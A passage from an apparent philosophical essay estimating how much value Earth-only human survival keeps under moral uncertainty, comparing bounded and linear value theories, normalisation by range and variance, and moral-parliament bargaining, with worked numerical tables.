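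The people might also survive without what Frick values. The paper *'Humanity'* argues that most people, when pressed, don't think humanity is simply all living humans, and that it seems more like a corporate entity independent of its parts. A country can cease to exist without any of its citizens dying, and someone who thinks of humanity similarly might say it ended when it lost control of its own future.

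How far b falls also depends on how a theory combines different goods. If a theory adds up their contributions, and self-government contributes a fifth of the value of a flourishing Earth, losing it completely lowers b from 0.8 to 0.64. Forethought suggests that the value of a future may instead be the product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In its example, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021 because one factor is so low.

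The table below gives the share for someone who splits their credence evenly between the linear and bounded theories. The last column uses one flourishing, self-governing Earth as the common unit.

| Effect of AI control on the bounded theory | b | Share if k is 1 | Share with the common unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 0.8 | 0.40 | 2.0 × 10^-22 |
| Self-government lost, a fifth of the total | 0.64 | 0.32 | 1.8 × 10^-22 |
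| Autonomy factor halved | 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.5 × 10^-22 |
| Autonomy factor cut to a tenth | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.1 × 10^-22 |

If k is 1, Earth-only survival keeps a share of attainable value practically equal to b times credence in the bounded theory. That share is more than half only if credence in the linear theory is below 0.375 when b is 0.8, or below about 0.22 when b is 0.64. If b is 0.5 or less, even complete certainty in the bounded theory is not enough. With the common unit, b makes almost no difference.

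### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

The test case puts a ceiling on the value humanity adds. Forethought considers a ceiling on the value of the whole universe more natural, although such a ceiling makes a bounded theory nearly linear in practice. Suppose that B star systems beyond our reach are already flourishing, and that a universe with x flourishing systems has a value of x/(x + 0.25). Earth-only survival raises x from B to B + 1, and the full outcome raises it from B to B + 10^22. The share of value that Earth-only survival keeps is the first increase in value divided by the second.

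| Systems already flourishing elsewhere (B) | Share of Earth-only survival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 10^-6 |
| 10^22 | 2 × 10^-22 |
| 10^24 | 10^-22 |

One flourishing alien system nearly halves the share. With 10^24 of them, the share is the same as on the linear theory. A curve that bends later also lowers the share. For the curve x/(x + h), which bends later when h is larger, the share is (B + h + 10^22)/(10^22 × (B + h + 1)). B and h appear only as a sum, so raising h lowers the share exactly as adding alien systems does.

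We don't know whether aliens exist, but there is plenty of room for them. According to Tarsney and Thomas, the universe must be at least 154 times larger than the part we could ever reach. If life arises independently in many places, more than 99 per cent of life is beyond our reach.

Tarsney and Thomas also proved that average and variable value views rank our options in the same way as a critical-level view when the background population is large enough. The background population is everyone whose existence and wellbeing will be the same whatever we choose, and its average wellbeing is the critical level.

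The average view shows why. Suppose the background population has Z people with average wellbeing α, and we add n people with average wellbeing w. Average wellbeing then rises by n(w − α)/(Z + n). If Z is tiny compared with n, the rise is close to w − α no matter how many people we add. If Z is enormous compared with n, the rise is about n(w − α)/Z, so adding twice as many people does about twice as much good.

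The same formula gives the share of the full outcome's value that Earth-only survival keeps on the average view. Suppose 10^17 more people would live in the Earth-only outcome and 10^39 in the full outcome (10^32 at a time for a billion years), and that they all have the same wellbeing, above the background average.

| Background population | Size | Share of Earth-only survival |
|---|---|---|
| Past mammals, weighted by lifespan and brain cells | 10^13 | 0.9999 |
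| Past mammals, each counted as one | 6.6 × 10^17 | 0.13 |
| Past vertebrates, each counted as one | 5 × 10^20 | 0.0002 |
| A hundred civilisations as large as the full outcome | 10^41 | 10^-22 |

The first three sizes come from Tarsney and Thomas. For mammals, they multiplied a low estimate of 10^11 wild mammals alive at any time by an annual death rate of 10 per cent and by the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out. Even without aliens, the share falls well below half, provided a mouse counts as much as a person in the average. If a mouse counts for a fiftieth of a person, as the philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested, and mice stand in for all mammals, the share is still about 0.9.

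A large background population also makes Earth-only survival much more valuable compared with benefits to people alive today. Tarsney and Thomas considered a present generation of 10^10 people with wellbeing 1 and a future population of 10^17 with wellbeing 2, about as many as could live on Earth. They asked how much wellbeing people today should give up, on the average view, to lower the risk of losing that future. With no background population, cutting the risk by one in a billion justifies a loss of only two billionths of a unit per person. With 10^20 background individuals at wellbeing 0, it justifies a loss of 0.02 per person, or 2 per cent of their wellbeing. On the average view, a future on Earth is then very valuable, and a future among the stars is even more valuable.

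Defenders of these views could reply that when we make decisions, we should count only people in our causal future, whom our choices might still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the appealing idea that we should make the whole world better. They also show that this restriction can set people with the same values against each other. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the highest average wellbeing among people in their own causal future. Ann chooses first. She can create either a person with wellbeing 0, who will die before Ben's choice, or a person with wellbeing −1, who will still be alive. Ben then creates either three people with wellbeing 5 or one with wellbeing 6.

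If Ann creates the person with wellbeing 0, Ben ignores that person and creates the one person at 6, for an average of 3 by Ann's count. If Ann creates the miserable person, Ben creates the three people at 5 because that raises the average more, to 3.5. So Ann creates the miserable person, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which averages 3.75 by Ann's count and 5 by Ben's.

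### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

A ceiling on humanity's own contribution, as in the test case, avoids the problem of background populations. But it conflicts with a principle called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of goodness, and a better chance of reaching at least one level. It seems obvious that anyone who wants the world to be better should choose the dominant option.

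Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, give an example in which a fair coin decides how good the world will be if we do nothing. With one set of numbers, the choice looks like this:

| Option | Goodness if heads | Goodness if tails | Our contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 | 10 either way |
| Option B | 10 | 21 | 0 if heads, 21 if tails |

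Option A gives equal chances of a total value of 10 or 20, and option B gives equal chances of 10 or 21, so option B dominates. But suppose we value only our own contribution d, on the curve d/(d + 0.25), and we contribute 10 for certain under option A and either 0 or 21 under option B. Option A is then worth 0.98, and option B is worth either 0 or 0.99, which averages to 0.49, so we would choose option A. We would still choose it if the 21 were a billion, because the curve never reaches 1 and option B's average therefore stays below 0.5.

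Greaves and colleagues discuss people who dislike risk in the difference they make, and a ceiling on that difference produces the same dislike. They conclude that such preferences can't come from pure benevolence, but they don't call them wrong. They also show that people with these preferences can jointly do worse than they needed to. In their example, two people each choose between saving two lives with a little harm and gambling on saving four lives or none. Exactly one of the gambles will succeed. Both people choose the safe option, so together they save four lives with some harm. If both had gambled, they would have saved four lives with no harm.

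Civilisations could make the same mistake on a much larger scale. If a million of them each chose one safe planet over a 1 per cent chance of 10^22 star systems, they would have a million planets in total. If they all gambled instead, about 10,000 would succeed, and together those would have 10^26 star systems.

St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, suggests fixing this by sorting the possible results before comparing them. We compare the worst result of an option with the worst result of doing nothing, and the best with the best. In the example, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, option A gives 10 and 20, and option B gives 10 and 21. Option A then improves on doing nothing by 10 and 10, and option B by 10 and 11, so option B wins, as it should. The drawback is that the wellbeing of people we can't affect matters again, because it helps determine which results are best and worst.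 If we leave these people out before sorting, we can violate stochastic dominance again. St Jules also mentions the reply that stochastic dominance may not matter. Choosing option A leaves the world worse than option B would if the coin lands tails, but better if it lands heads.

### Counting goods and bads

A bounded theory also needs a rule for combining good and bad things. Separate counting applies the curve to goods and bads individually, then subtracts the results. Joint counting subtracts bads from goods first, then applies the curve once. Forethought finds separate counting more natural, but shows that it makes the value of large civilisations extremely fragile. The table below uses the test case's curve for both goods and bads, and assumes that a bad star system is as bad as a flourishing one is good.

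| World | Counted separately | Counted jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 systems, none bad | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10^22 systems, one bad | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 10^22 systems, one in a thousand bad | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Earth, nothing bad | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Earth, 1 per cent bad | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Earth, 10 per cent bad | 0.50 | 0.76 |

On separate counting, one bad system in 10^22 removes four-fifths of the value of a nearly perfect universe. Forethought uses this result to argue that a great future is hard to reach even on a bounded theory. But the result also favours Earth-only survival, because a small planet contains little bad in total. An Earth that is 1% bad scores almost four times as much as a universe with a single bad system. A civilisation could use the universe very well by ordinary standards and still have far more than one bad system in 10^22, so on this theory humanity would probably do better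 to stay on Earth.

The advantage of staying on Earth is even greater if there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, as the example of the suffering solar system suggests. If each bad solar system subtracts 0.8, a universe full of suffering has a value of −8 × 10^21, and a chance of about one in 10^22 of creating it would cancel out the value of the full outcome. Forethought concludes that human survival could have negative expected value on this view. A humanity confined to Earth could at worst ruin one planet, so its survival would be good in expectation as long as a flourishing Earth was more likely than an equally miserable one.

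This advantage depends on the assumption that AI does nothing good or bad with the rest of the universe. Suppose instead that the AI's projects would cause as much suffering as a million bad star systems, whether or not humanity survived, and that humanity would prevent this if it were in charge. If there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, the share of Earth-only survival falls to about one in a million, because nearly all the value of the full outcome comes from preventing that suffering.

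Joint counting avoids the extreme sensitivity to small amounts of bad, but Forethought finds it odd that a negligible addition can greatly change a universe's value. If a million galaxies of suffering are balanced exactly by many galaxies of happiness, the universe is worth 0 on joint counting, the same as extinction. Adding one flourishing planet raises its value to 0.8. Forethought concludes that most of the value of the best future is easy to achieve only on a narrow and implausible kind of bounded theory, one that sets a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes and counts goods and bads jointly.

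### Defending a ceiling centred on humanity

The objection from stochastic dominance has less force against a special concern for humanity than against a theory about what makes the whole universe better. Parents who choose a secure life for their own child over a risky one are not making a mistake just because a stranger's child would do well whenever theirs did badly. Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the human species are partial in this way, because they come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. Such attachments could be as strong on a single planet as in a civilisation spanning galaxies.

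On this defence, a share of 0.8 would mean that people keep 80% of what they have special reason to care about. They could accept that figure and still agree that the universe as a whole had lost almost everything of value. Someone averaging over theories of impartial value could therefore reasonably leave the figure out.

A defender who wants the ceiling on value to be part of an impartial theory can compare that theory's problems with those of the linear theory, which implies that a one-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future is better than the certainty of common-sense utopia. People can reasonably be more confident that this implication is false than that stochastic dominance holds for every kind of value, especially since every theory of population has some unwelcome implication. This is a good reason to take the bounded theory seriously, but not to be anywhere near certain of it.

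The defender might also argue that what humanity contributes is unlike anything else in the universe. No number of alien civilisations would produce Bach's music or the Tamil language, so their existence doesn't make these things less valuable. That would explain why the ceiling applies to humanity's contribution and why background populations don't dilute it. But humans spread across 10^22 star systems would develop new languages and kinds of music that could never exist on Earth, and each of those would be unique too. To keep the share high, the defender has to say that variety eventually stops adding value and one planet can provide most of the variety worth having.

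## Giving every theory equal stakes: normalisation by range and by variance

With one flourishing Earth as the common unit, someone with equal credence in the two theories gets a share of 2 × 10^-22. Someone certain of the linear theory gets 10^-22, so moving half their credence to the bounded theory hardly changes the result. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the theories are on the wrong scales. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) start from the "principle of equal say", which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over a person's decisions.

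They illustrate the need for equal say with someone who is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001 per cent to a view on which nobody may lie unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If the common unit is one life saved, which seems natural because both views value saving lives, maximising expected moral value forbids a lie that would save billions of people, because a millionth of 10^100 lives is still 10^94. Giving the two views equal say would prevent this by shrinking the second view's numbers before averaging.

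Normalisation rescales theories so that some statistic of their values is the same for each. Economists have long faced a similar problem in comparing people's preferences. Alice prefers coffee to tea and Bob prefers beer to vodka, but their rankings don't show whose preference is stronger. One old solution is to score each person's best alternative 1 and their worst 0.

It isn't clear that theories can be treated unfairly, as people can. If little is at stake in a choice according to some theory, a faithful description of the theory should give that choice low stakes. MacAskill and colleagues accept this objection to using equal say to find out how theories really compare. They defend equal say only where there is no fact about how two theories compare, since a person still has to decide and needs a scale that favours neither theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe another use, for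 people who think theories do compare but don't want a theory they hardly believe to control their choices. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare.

Normalisation therefore matters most to someone who rejects the common unit. Anyone convinced that one flourishing Earth is worth the same on both theories already has a value for k, the ratio of the stakes on the linear theory to the stakes on the bounded theory. They would need a further reason to replace it.

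### Equal ranges

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a "principle of equity among moral theories". It treats the best option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. Lockhart compared it to an election, in which each vote counts once however strongly the voter feels. If V(x) is the value of option x on some theory, and the theory's lowest and highest values are m and M, then

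normalised value = (V(x) − m) / (M − m)

In the test case, extinction is the worst outcome and the full outcome is the best on both theories, so both scales run from 0 to 1 and k equals 1. At even credence, the share of Earth-only survival is the average of 10^-22 and 0.8, or 0.40.

This figure depends on which outcomes we include. Suppose we add a universe full of suffering. On the linear theory, it might be as bad as the full outcome is good, doubling the theory's range to 2k. If the bounded theory has a ceiling but no floor, the same universe scores about −8 × 10^21, as in the earlier example with bad solar systems. The ranges are then equal when k is about 4 × 10^21, and the share drops from 0.40 to 3 × 10^-22. Yet adding this universe doesn't change either theory's ranking of the original three outcomes or of any gamble between them.

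Lockhart's version uses only the options in the decision at hand, which gives an odd result when there are two. Consider a choice between certain Earth-only survival and a gamble with chance v of the full outcome and extinction otherwise. For any v between 10^-22 and 0.8, the gamble is better on the linear theory and certain survival is better on the bounded one. Each theory's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the option preferred by the theory with more credence always comes out ahead. Lowering credence in the linear theory from 0.51 to 0.49 therefore raises the share from 10^-22 to 0.8. At exactly even credence, every such gamble ties with certain survival, so there is no single share.

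Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call methods of this kind narrow, and show that they can also make a person's choices form a cycle. Suppose someone has credence 0.4 in a theory that ranks three options C, B, A from best to worst, 0.3 in one that ranks them A, C, B, and 0.3 in one that ranks them B, A, C. Offered two options at a time, the person picks B over A and C over B, each with 0.7 of their credence in favour, but A over C with 0.6. Broad methods avoid this by using one scale for all the decisions a person might face. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer narrow methods anyway, partly because nobody can tell where an option stands among all possible options. That may be a good reason when someone has to make a single choice. But a share is supposed to measure how good an outcome is, so it should not depend on which alternative is on offer, and only a broad method can ensure this.

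Even a broad version of range normalisation ignores everything between the extremes. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' example, Sophie has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. Her remaining credence is in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. On the absolutist theory the lie is among the worst things she could do, so equal ranges make it as bad as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian theory, and she must tell the truth. If the lie would save four people, and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, saving them is worth four lives out of a range of twenty billion. Her credence in the absolutist theory would have to fall to about 2 × 10^-10 before she could lie.

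Range normalisation gives the absolutist theory far too much influence here, because that theory puts almost every option at the top or bottom of its scale, while the options in most choices differ by only a tiny part of the utilitarian theory's scale. Two theories with equal ranges can therefore differ greatly in how often and how strongly they affect a decision.

The range is also only one of many gaps we could equalise. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why we should not equalise the gap between the mean and the best option, and the economist Amartya Sen had earlier suggested a rule that amounts to equalising the gap between the worst option and the mean. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both by comparing two mirror-image theories. On the first theory, a few options are terrible and the rest are about equally good, while on the second, a few are wonderful and the rest are about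 equally bad. It would be strange to give either theory more influence, but equalising Sepielli's gap favours the first and equalising Sen's favours the second.

### Equal variances

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose equalising the variance, which measures how widely a theory's values are spread around their average. If outcome i has value V_i and weight w_i, and the weights add up to 1, then

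mean μ = Σ w_i V_i

variance σ² = Σ w_i (V_i − μ)²

normalised value = (V_i − μ) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation, and the normalised value is called a z-score. Subtracting the mean doesn't change how options compare, so only dividing by σ affects the comparison.

Suppose the three outcomes in the test case have equal weight. With the full outcome set at 1 on each theory, the linear values are practically 0, 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.471. The bounded values are 0, 0.8 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.432. Dividing each theory's values by its own standard deviation gives a k of 0.432/0.471, or 0.92, and a share of 0.8/1.92, or about 0.42.

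Normalising by variance also gives a better result for Sophie. The absolutist theory's values form two clusters far apart, so their standard deviation is large. Normalisation therefore shrinks them relative to the values of a theory whose values mostly lie close together.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two more general arguments for variance. One begins with a theory on which all options are equally good. Such a theory never affects a decision, so we can measure another theory's influence by its distance from complete indifference. If we plot each theory's values as a point, with one axis for each option, the indifferent theories form a diagonal line. A point's straight-line distance from that line is proportional to the theory's standard deviation, so theories at equal distances have equal variance. In the test case the distances are 0.816 for the linear theory and 0.748 for the bounded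 one, which have the same ratio as the standard deviations above.

Other ways of measuring distance give different normalisations. Adding up the differences along each axis means equalising the average distance from the median value, while taking only the largest difference gives range normalisation again. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think straight-line distance is the most natural measure because it treats all directions alike, but they admit that it isn't obviously the right one.

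Their other argument uses voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. Imagine a person who has no idea how their credence will be divided among theories, and then adds a tiny amount to one of them. The chance that this reverses the person's choice between two options is proportional to the gap between the options on that theory. A larger gap also makes the reversal matter more on the theory's own terms. The expected gain is the chance multiplied by the gap, so it is proportional to the gap squared. Averaging squared gaps over all pairs of options gives twice the variance, so theories have equal say when their variances are equal. If only the chance of a reversal mattered, equal say would instead mean equalising the average gap.

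Variance normalisation is the only method that both arguments can support, which is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer it. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about earlier work with the same three researchers, reaches a less confident conclusion and says that in a certain sense the search for a principled method failed. It also notes that under any method that respects unanimous agreement and doesn't let one theory dictate, adding or removing an irrelevant option can change the ranking of the others. Gustafsson's objection about series of choices, described earlier, applies to variance normalisation too.

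### The weight given to each outcome

Counting the three outcomes equally assumes that there are exactly three. Listing extinction by plague, by nuclear war and by AI as separate outcomes would change the variances. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting one option into two morally equivalent versions raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the theories no longer have equal influence.

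They solve this by giving each option a weight, or measure, that is shared out when the option is divided. If extinction has a weight of one third, its three versions can have a ninth each, and the result stays the same. The result then no longer depends on how finely we describe the outcomes, but someone still has to choose the weights.

Let q be the weight on the full outcome, with the rest split equally between extinction and Earth-only survival. The table below gives the share at even credence for each of the four measures of spread that the arguments above could support.

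| Weight on the full outcome, q | Equal range | Equal variance | Equal average distance from the median | Equal average gap between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.0001 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |

The range doesn't depend on the weights, so its column never changes. In the other columns, the share falls as the full outcome's weight falls. The linear theory values both extinction and Earth-only survival at practically 0, so when those two have nearly all the weight, its variance is small and comes almost entirely from the rare full outcome. Normalisation therefore scales the theory up. The bounded theory still puts a large gap between extinction and a flourishing Earth, so its standard deviation hardly changes.

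When q is small, the linear theory's standard deviation is about √q and the bounded theory's is about 0.4, so k is about 0.4/√q and the share at even credence is about 2√q. If q is one in a million, the share is 0.002. If q is zero, the only possible outcomes are extinction and Earth-only survival, and equalising variance gives one flourishing Earth the same value under both theories. This is equivalent to using the common unit, so k is 8 × 10^21 and the share is 2 × 10^-22. Variance normalisation, which was meant to stop the linear theory from dominating, can therefore let it dominate as completely as the common unit does.

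The share also depends on how weight is split between extinction and Earth-only survival. If extinction has almost no weight, the relevant gap is only from 0.8 to 1 on the bounded theory but from 0 to 1 on the linear theory, so k is 0.2 and the share is 0.67. The share can therefore be as high as two thirds or as low as 2 × 10^-22 with the same three outcomes, credences and rule.

### Three theories with a worst future

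Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* averages three theories, with a credence of one third in each. These theories show how much more can change when the list of futures includes a terrible one. The paper values four futures as follows.

| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
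| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Averaging these numbers as they stand gives common-sense utopia the value of 0.533 mentioned earlier. Forethought then compares two options. The safety-focused option has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia.

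If all three theories have the same gap between extinction and the best future, Forethought finds the safety-focused option much better and the upside-focused one far worse than extinction. With variance normalisation, the safety-focused option is only slightly better than the upside-focused one. With pairwise comparison, which uses the points of agreement about suffering described earlier, the upside-focused option is far better.

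*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a collection that includes the essay, also lists two other gaps that could be held equal across theories, one from the worst future to extinction and one from the worst future to the best. The next table applies all five methods, taking dystopia to be the worst feasible future and a near-best future to be worth 1. Extinction is set at 0 in every row, but the units differ between rows, so the two options can be compared only within a row.

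| What is equal on all three theories | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option | Share of common-sense utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 | 0.53 |
| Worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Variance, all four futures weighted equally | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Pairwise agreement | 167 | 1,667 | 0.00026 |

The −333 in the first row comes almost entirely from the theory with no floor. On that theory, a 10 per cent chance of dystopia lowers expected value by 1,000 times the value of the best future, and this scaling does not reduce that loss. The next three methods divide the theory's values by several thousand, which removes most of its influence. Pairwise comparison leaves that theory's values unchanged and multiplies the unbounded theory's values by 10,000.

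In the variance row, the upside-focused option is ahead, although Forethought's own variance calculation put the safety-focused option slightly ahead. The two calculations use the same method and theories but weight the futures differently, which can change the ranking when two options are this close.

Forethought cautiously concludes that the unbounded theory should have more influence on choices among futures better than extinction. Its reason is that, under the statistical and non-statistical methods it finds most plausible, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded theory than on either bounded one. With the four futures weighted equally, normalising by variance makes the gap 1.41 on the unbounded theory and 1.27 on the theory bounded above and below. That difference is too small to make common-sense utopia nearly worthless, which only the pairwise method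 does in this example.

### When the universe turns out to be larger

Forethought objects to all three methods that equalise the gap between two outcomes, because the best and worst feasible futures depend on how much of the universe humanity can affect. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that this region is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone equalising ranges would then have had to give the unbounded theory less than a billionth of its previous weight in any choice whose effects were of a known size. Forethought calls this absurd, since learning about distant galaxies shouldn't make a theory irrelevant to decisions that don't involve them.

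The share in the test case doesn't show the problem because it stays at about 0.40. With k fixed at 1, one more flourishing system is worth 10^-13 on the linear theory if 10^13 star systems are within reach, but only 10^-22 if 10^22 are, even though the system and the people in it are the same.

The best reply is to include universes of different sizes in the normalisation from the start. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend weighting options by a person's fundamental prior, the degrees of belief the person would have before learning anything about the world, so that the scale doesn't shift each time the person learns something. This fixed scale also answers Forethought's objection. Suppose the prior includes a universe with 10^13 star systems and one with 10^22, and we equalise ranges over both together. Then k is 1 in the larger universe and 10^-9 in the smaller one, and one more system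 is worth 10^-22 in either. Finding out that we live in the larger universe rather than the smaller one now raises the stakes on the linear theory a billionfold, which is the right direction.

But the prior should presumably include universes much larger than ours. Range normalisation then depends on the largest one, and if there is no largest, the linear theory has an infinite range and the method fails. Greaves and Ord note that range normalisation works only for theories whose values are bounded. Variance normalisation can handle some unbounded theories if the chance of extreme values falls quickly enough. The linear theory has a finite variance only if the chance of being able to settle at least n star systems falls faster than 1/n² as n grows.

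Even when the variance is finite, very unlikely universes can determine the result. When q is 0.01, the share is 0.16. If we add a weight of one in a million on a full outcome in a universe a million times larger than ours, the linear theory's standard deviation rises from about 0.1 to about 1,000, in units of the full outcome in our universe. As a result, k falls from 4 to 0.0004 and the share rises to 0.80.

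Forethought mentions a related way to resist its own conclusion. Someone who held an unbounded theory but knew nothing about the actual world would want most of their influence in worlds where they could create more value than ours could ever contain. If equal say means that each theory gets a fixed amount of influence, an unbounded theory with most of its influence in those worlds should have very little left for decisions here. The reply to the larger-universe objection therefore prevents astronomical discoveries from reducing the linear theory's influence, but only because universes that probably don't exist have already reduced it.

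### Choosing the weights

A person could weight outcomes by how likely they now think each one is. Suppose they become more pessimistic about AI and lower the probability of the full outcome from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, with the rest still split equally between extinction and Earth-only survival. Equal variance would then require them to lower the share from 0.41 to 0.16, even though they have learned nothing about how good any of the outcomes would be. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out another problem with using current credences. A person may know that they ought to choose one option now, but also that once they have chosen it, the theories will be rescaled and they will wish they had chosen the other.

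The fundamental prior avoids both problems because it never changes, but what it contains is much less clear. For subjective Bayesians, who allow a wide range of starting beliefs, it is just a psychological fact about the person. Objective Bayesians hold that rationality limits which starting beliefs are acceptable, but there is no agreed starting belief about the sizes of possible civilisations. Three simple candidates give very different results in the test case.

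| Weights on civilisations of different sizes | k | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every number of star systems from 0 to 10^22 equally likely | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.80 |
| Half on extinction, half spread evenly over the orders of magnitude from 1 to 10^22 | 7 | 0.10 |
| Half on extinction, half on one star system | 8 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^-22 |

In the first row, almost all the weight is on civilisations with more than 10^20 star systems. The bounded theory assigns practically the same value to all of these, so normalisation magnifies the differences it does assign. The second row gives the range from ten to a hundred systems as much weight as the range from 10^20 to 10^21. Both rows represent ignorance about size, the first in terms of the number of systems and the second in terms of its logarithm, and ignorance alone gives no reason to prefer either.

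Equal say is supposed to apply to decisions, so we might do better to weight the options a person might face, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do. Most of those options affect a few people on one planet. Suppose everyday options typically differ by a billionth of the value of a flourishing Earth, and one option in a million shifts the chance of the full outcome, as opposed to extinction, by one in a million. These rare options then account for nearly all the variance on the linear theory and a good part of it on the bounded theory, so k is about 1.3 and the share is 0.35. If everyday options instead typically differ by a ten-thousandth of that value, k is about 80,000 and the share is 0.00001.

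This is probably the most defensible way to choose weights, because it specifies what the theories have equal influence over. It also explains why the linear theory can deserve extra influence on questions about space. If that theory has little at stake in nearly all of a person's decisions, it can have more influence on the few where it has a great deal at stake, much as a political party might trade votes on minor issues for votes on its main one. But the calculation depends on how often people's choices affect the far future and by how much, and nobody has good estimates of either.

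Greaves and Ord reach a similar position about their own numerical cases, which relied on a common unit. They say that methods that give every theory equal say make it considerably harder for the total view to outweigh its rivals, though still possible on some versions. Whether it does depends on whether theories are normalised by range or by variance, on the set of options and, for variance, on the weights. They call whether the total view would prevail in realistic choices about extinction risk and settling space "an entirely open question".

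Suppose that, in the test case, someone has only 1 per cent credence in the linear theory. With equal ranges, the share is 0.79, so the linear theory hardly matters. With equal variances and the remaining weight split evenly, the share falls to 0.4 when q is about one in 60,000, and to 0.08 when q is about one in five million. Anyone who uses normalisation to defend a high share therefore has to argue that the full outcome deserves more weight than this, or that extinction deserves much less, while anyone using it to defend a tiny share has to rule out even a little weight on much larger universes.

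## Letting theories bargain: moral parliaments and the Nash solution

Normalisation puts every theory's values on one scale so that they can be averaged. Some philosophers prefer to avoid a common scale. They imagine representatives for each moral theory, give them power in proportion to a person's credence in that theory, and let them decide what the person should do. This approach doesn't require fixing k, the ratio between the two theories' stakes.

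### The moral parliament

In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom (2009) sketched the best-known version of this idea, the moral parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it, the delegates negotiate and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Newberry and Ord (2021) worked out the rules in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

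Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that the welfare of pigs and other vertebrates matters too, 10 per cent that clams also count, and 20 per cent that eating pork is always wrong. If she followed the theory she finds most plausible, she would eat the pie, which she is 60 per cent sure is wrong. In a parliament of 100 delegates, sixty would fight hard against the pie and ten of those would fight just as hard against the clams. Nobody would object strongly to the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect it to win.

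The voting rule affects whether delegates look for compromises like this. If the option with the most votes always wins, 51 delegates out of 100 can ignore the other 49. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional-chances voting, in which an option with 10 per cent of the votes has a 10 per cent chance of winning. Even a large majority then has a reason to offer a small minority a compromise in return for its votes. Before the vote, delegates can propose new options or trade their votes on one motion for votes on another.

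A real lottery would sometimes make people act on views they hardly believe. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain while they believe that a lottery will decide, and then adopt whichever option gets the most votes. Real politicians would discover the deception, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can assume they never do.

Suppose the parliament must choose between certain Earth-only survival and a gamble that gives the full outcome with probability g and extinction otherwise. For any g between 10^-22 and 0.8, the linear theory's delegates favour the gamble and the bounded theory's delegates favour survival. With only two options, they have nothing to negotiate about, so the larger group wins.

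A third option can change this. Suppose g is 0.1, credence is evenly split, and a delegate proposes a safer plan with a 6 per cent chance of the full outcome, a 6 per cent chance of extinction and an 88 per cent chance of Earth-only survival. The values below are scaled so that the full outcome is worth 1 on each theory.

| Option | Linear theory | Bounded theory |
|---|---|---|
| Earth-only survival | 10^-22 | 0.80 |
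| Gamble with g = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Coin toss between those two | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Safer plan | 0.06 | 0.76 |

Both groups of delegates prefer the safer plan to the coin toss they expect if they can't agree, so they all vote for the plan. Someone maximising expected moral value would choose it only if k were between about 0.6 and 17. With one flourishing Earth as the common unit, k is far larger than that, so the 10 per cent gamble has the higher expected value. Newberry and Ord consider it an advantage of the parliament that it finds such middle options, while averaging tends to select an extreme one.

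### Reading a share off a choice

The parliament chooses between options without assigning a value to any of them. To get a share from it, we have to raise g and look for the point where its choice switches from certain survival to the gamble. That point is the share as defined at the start if the person averages values, but if they bargain, it may depend on the other available options, and it may not exist.

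Plain majority voting gives a share, but the larger group alone sets it, because how much the losing side cares makes no difference in a single vote between two options. The share jumps from 0.8 to 10^-22 as credence in the linear theory passes one half, as it did under Lockhart's rule of equalising ranges over only the options at hand.

### The Nash product

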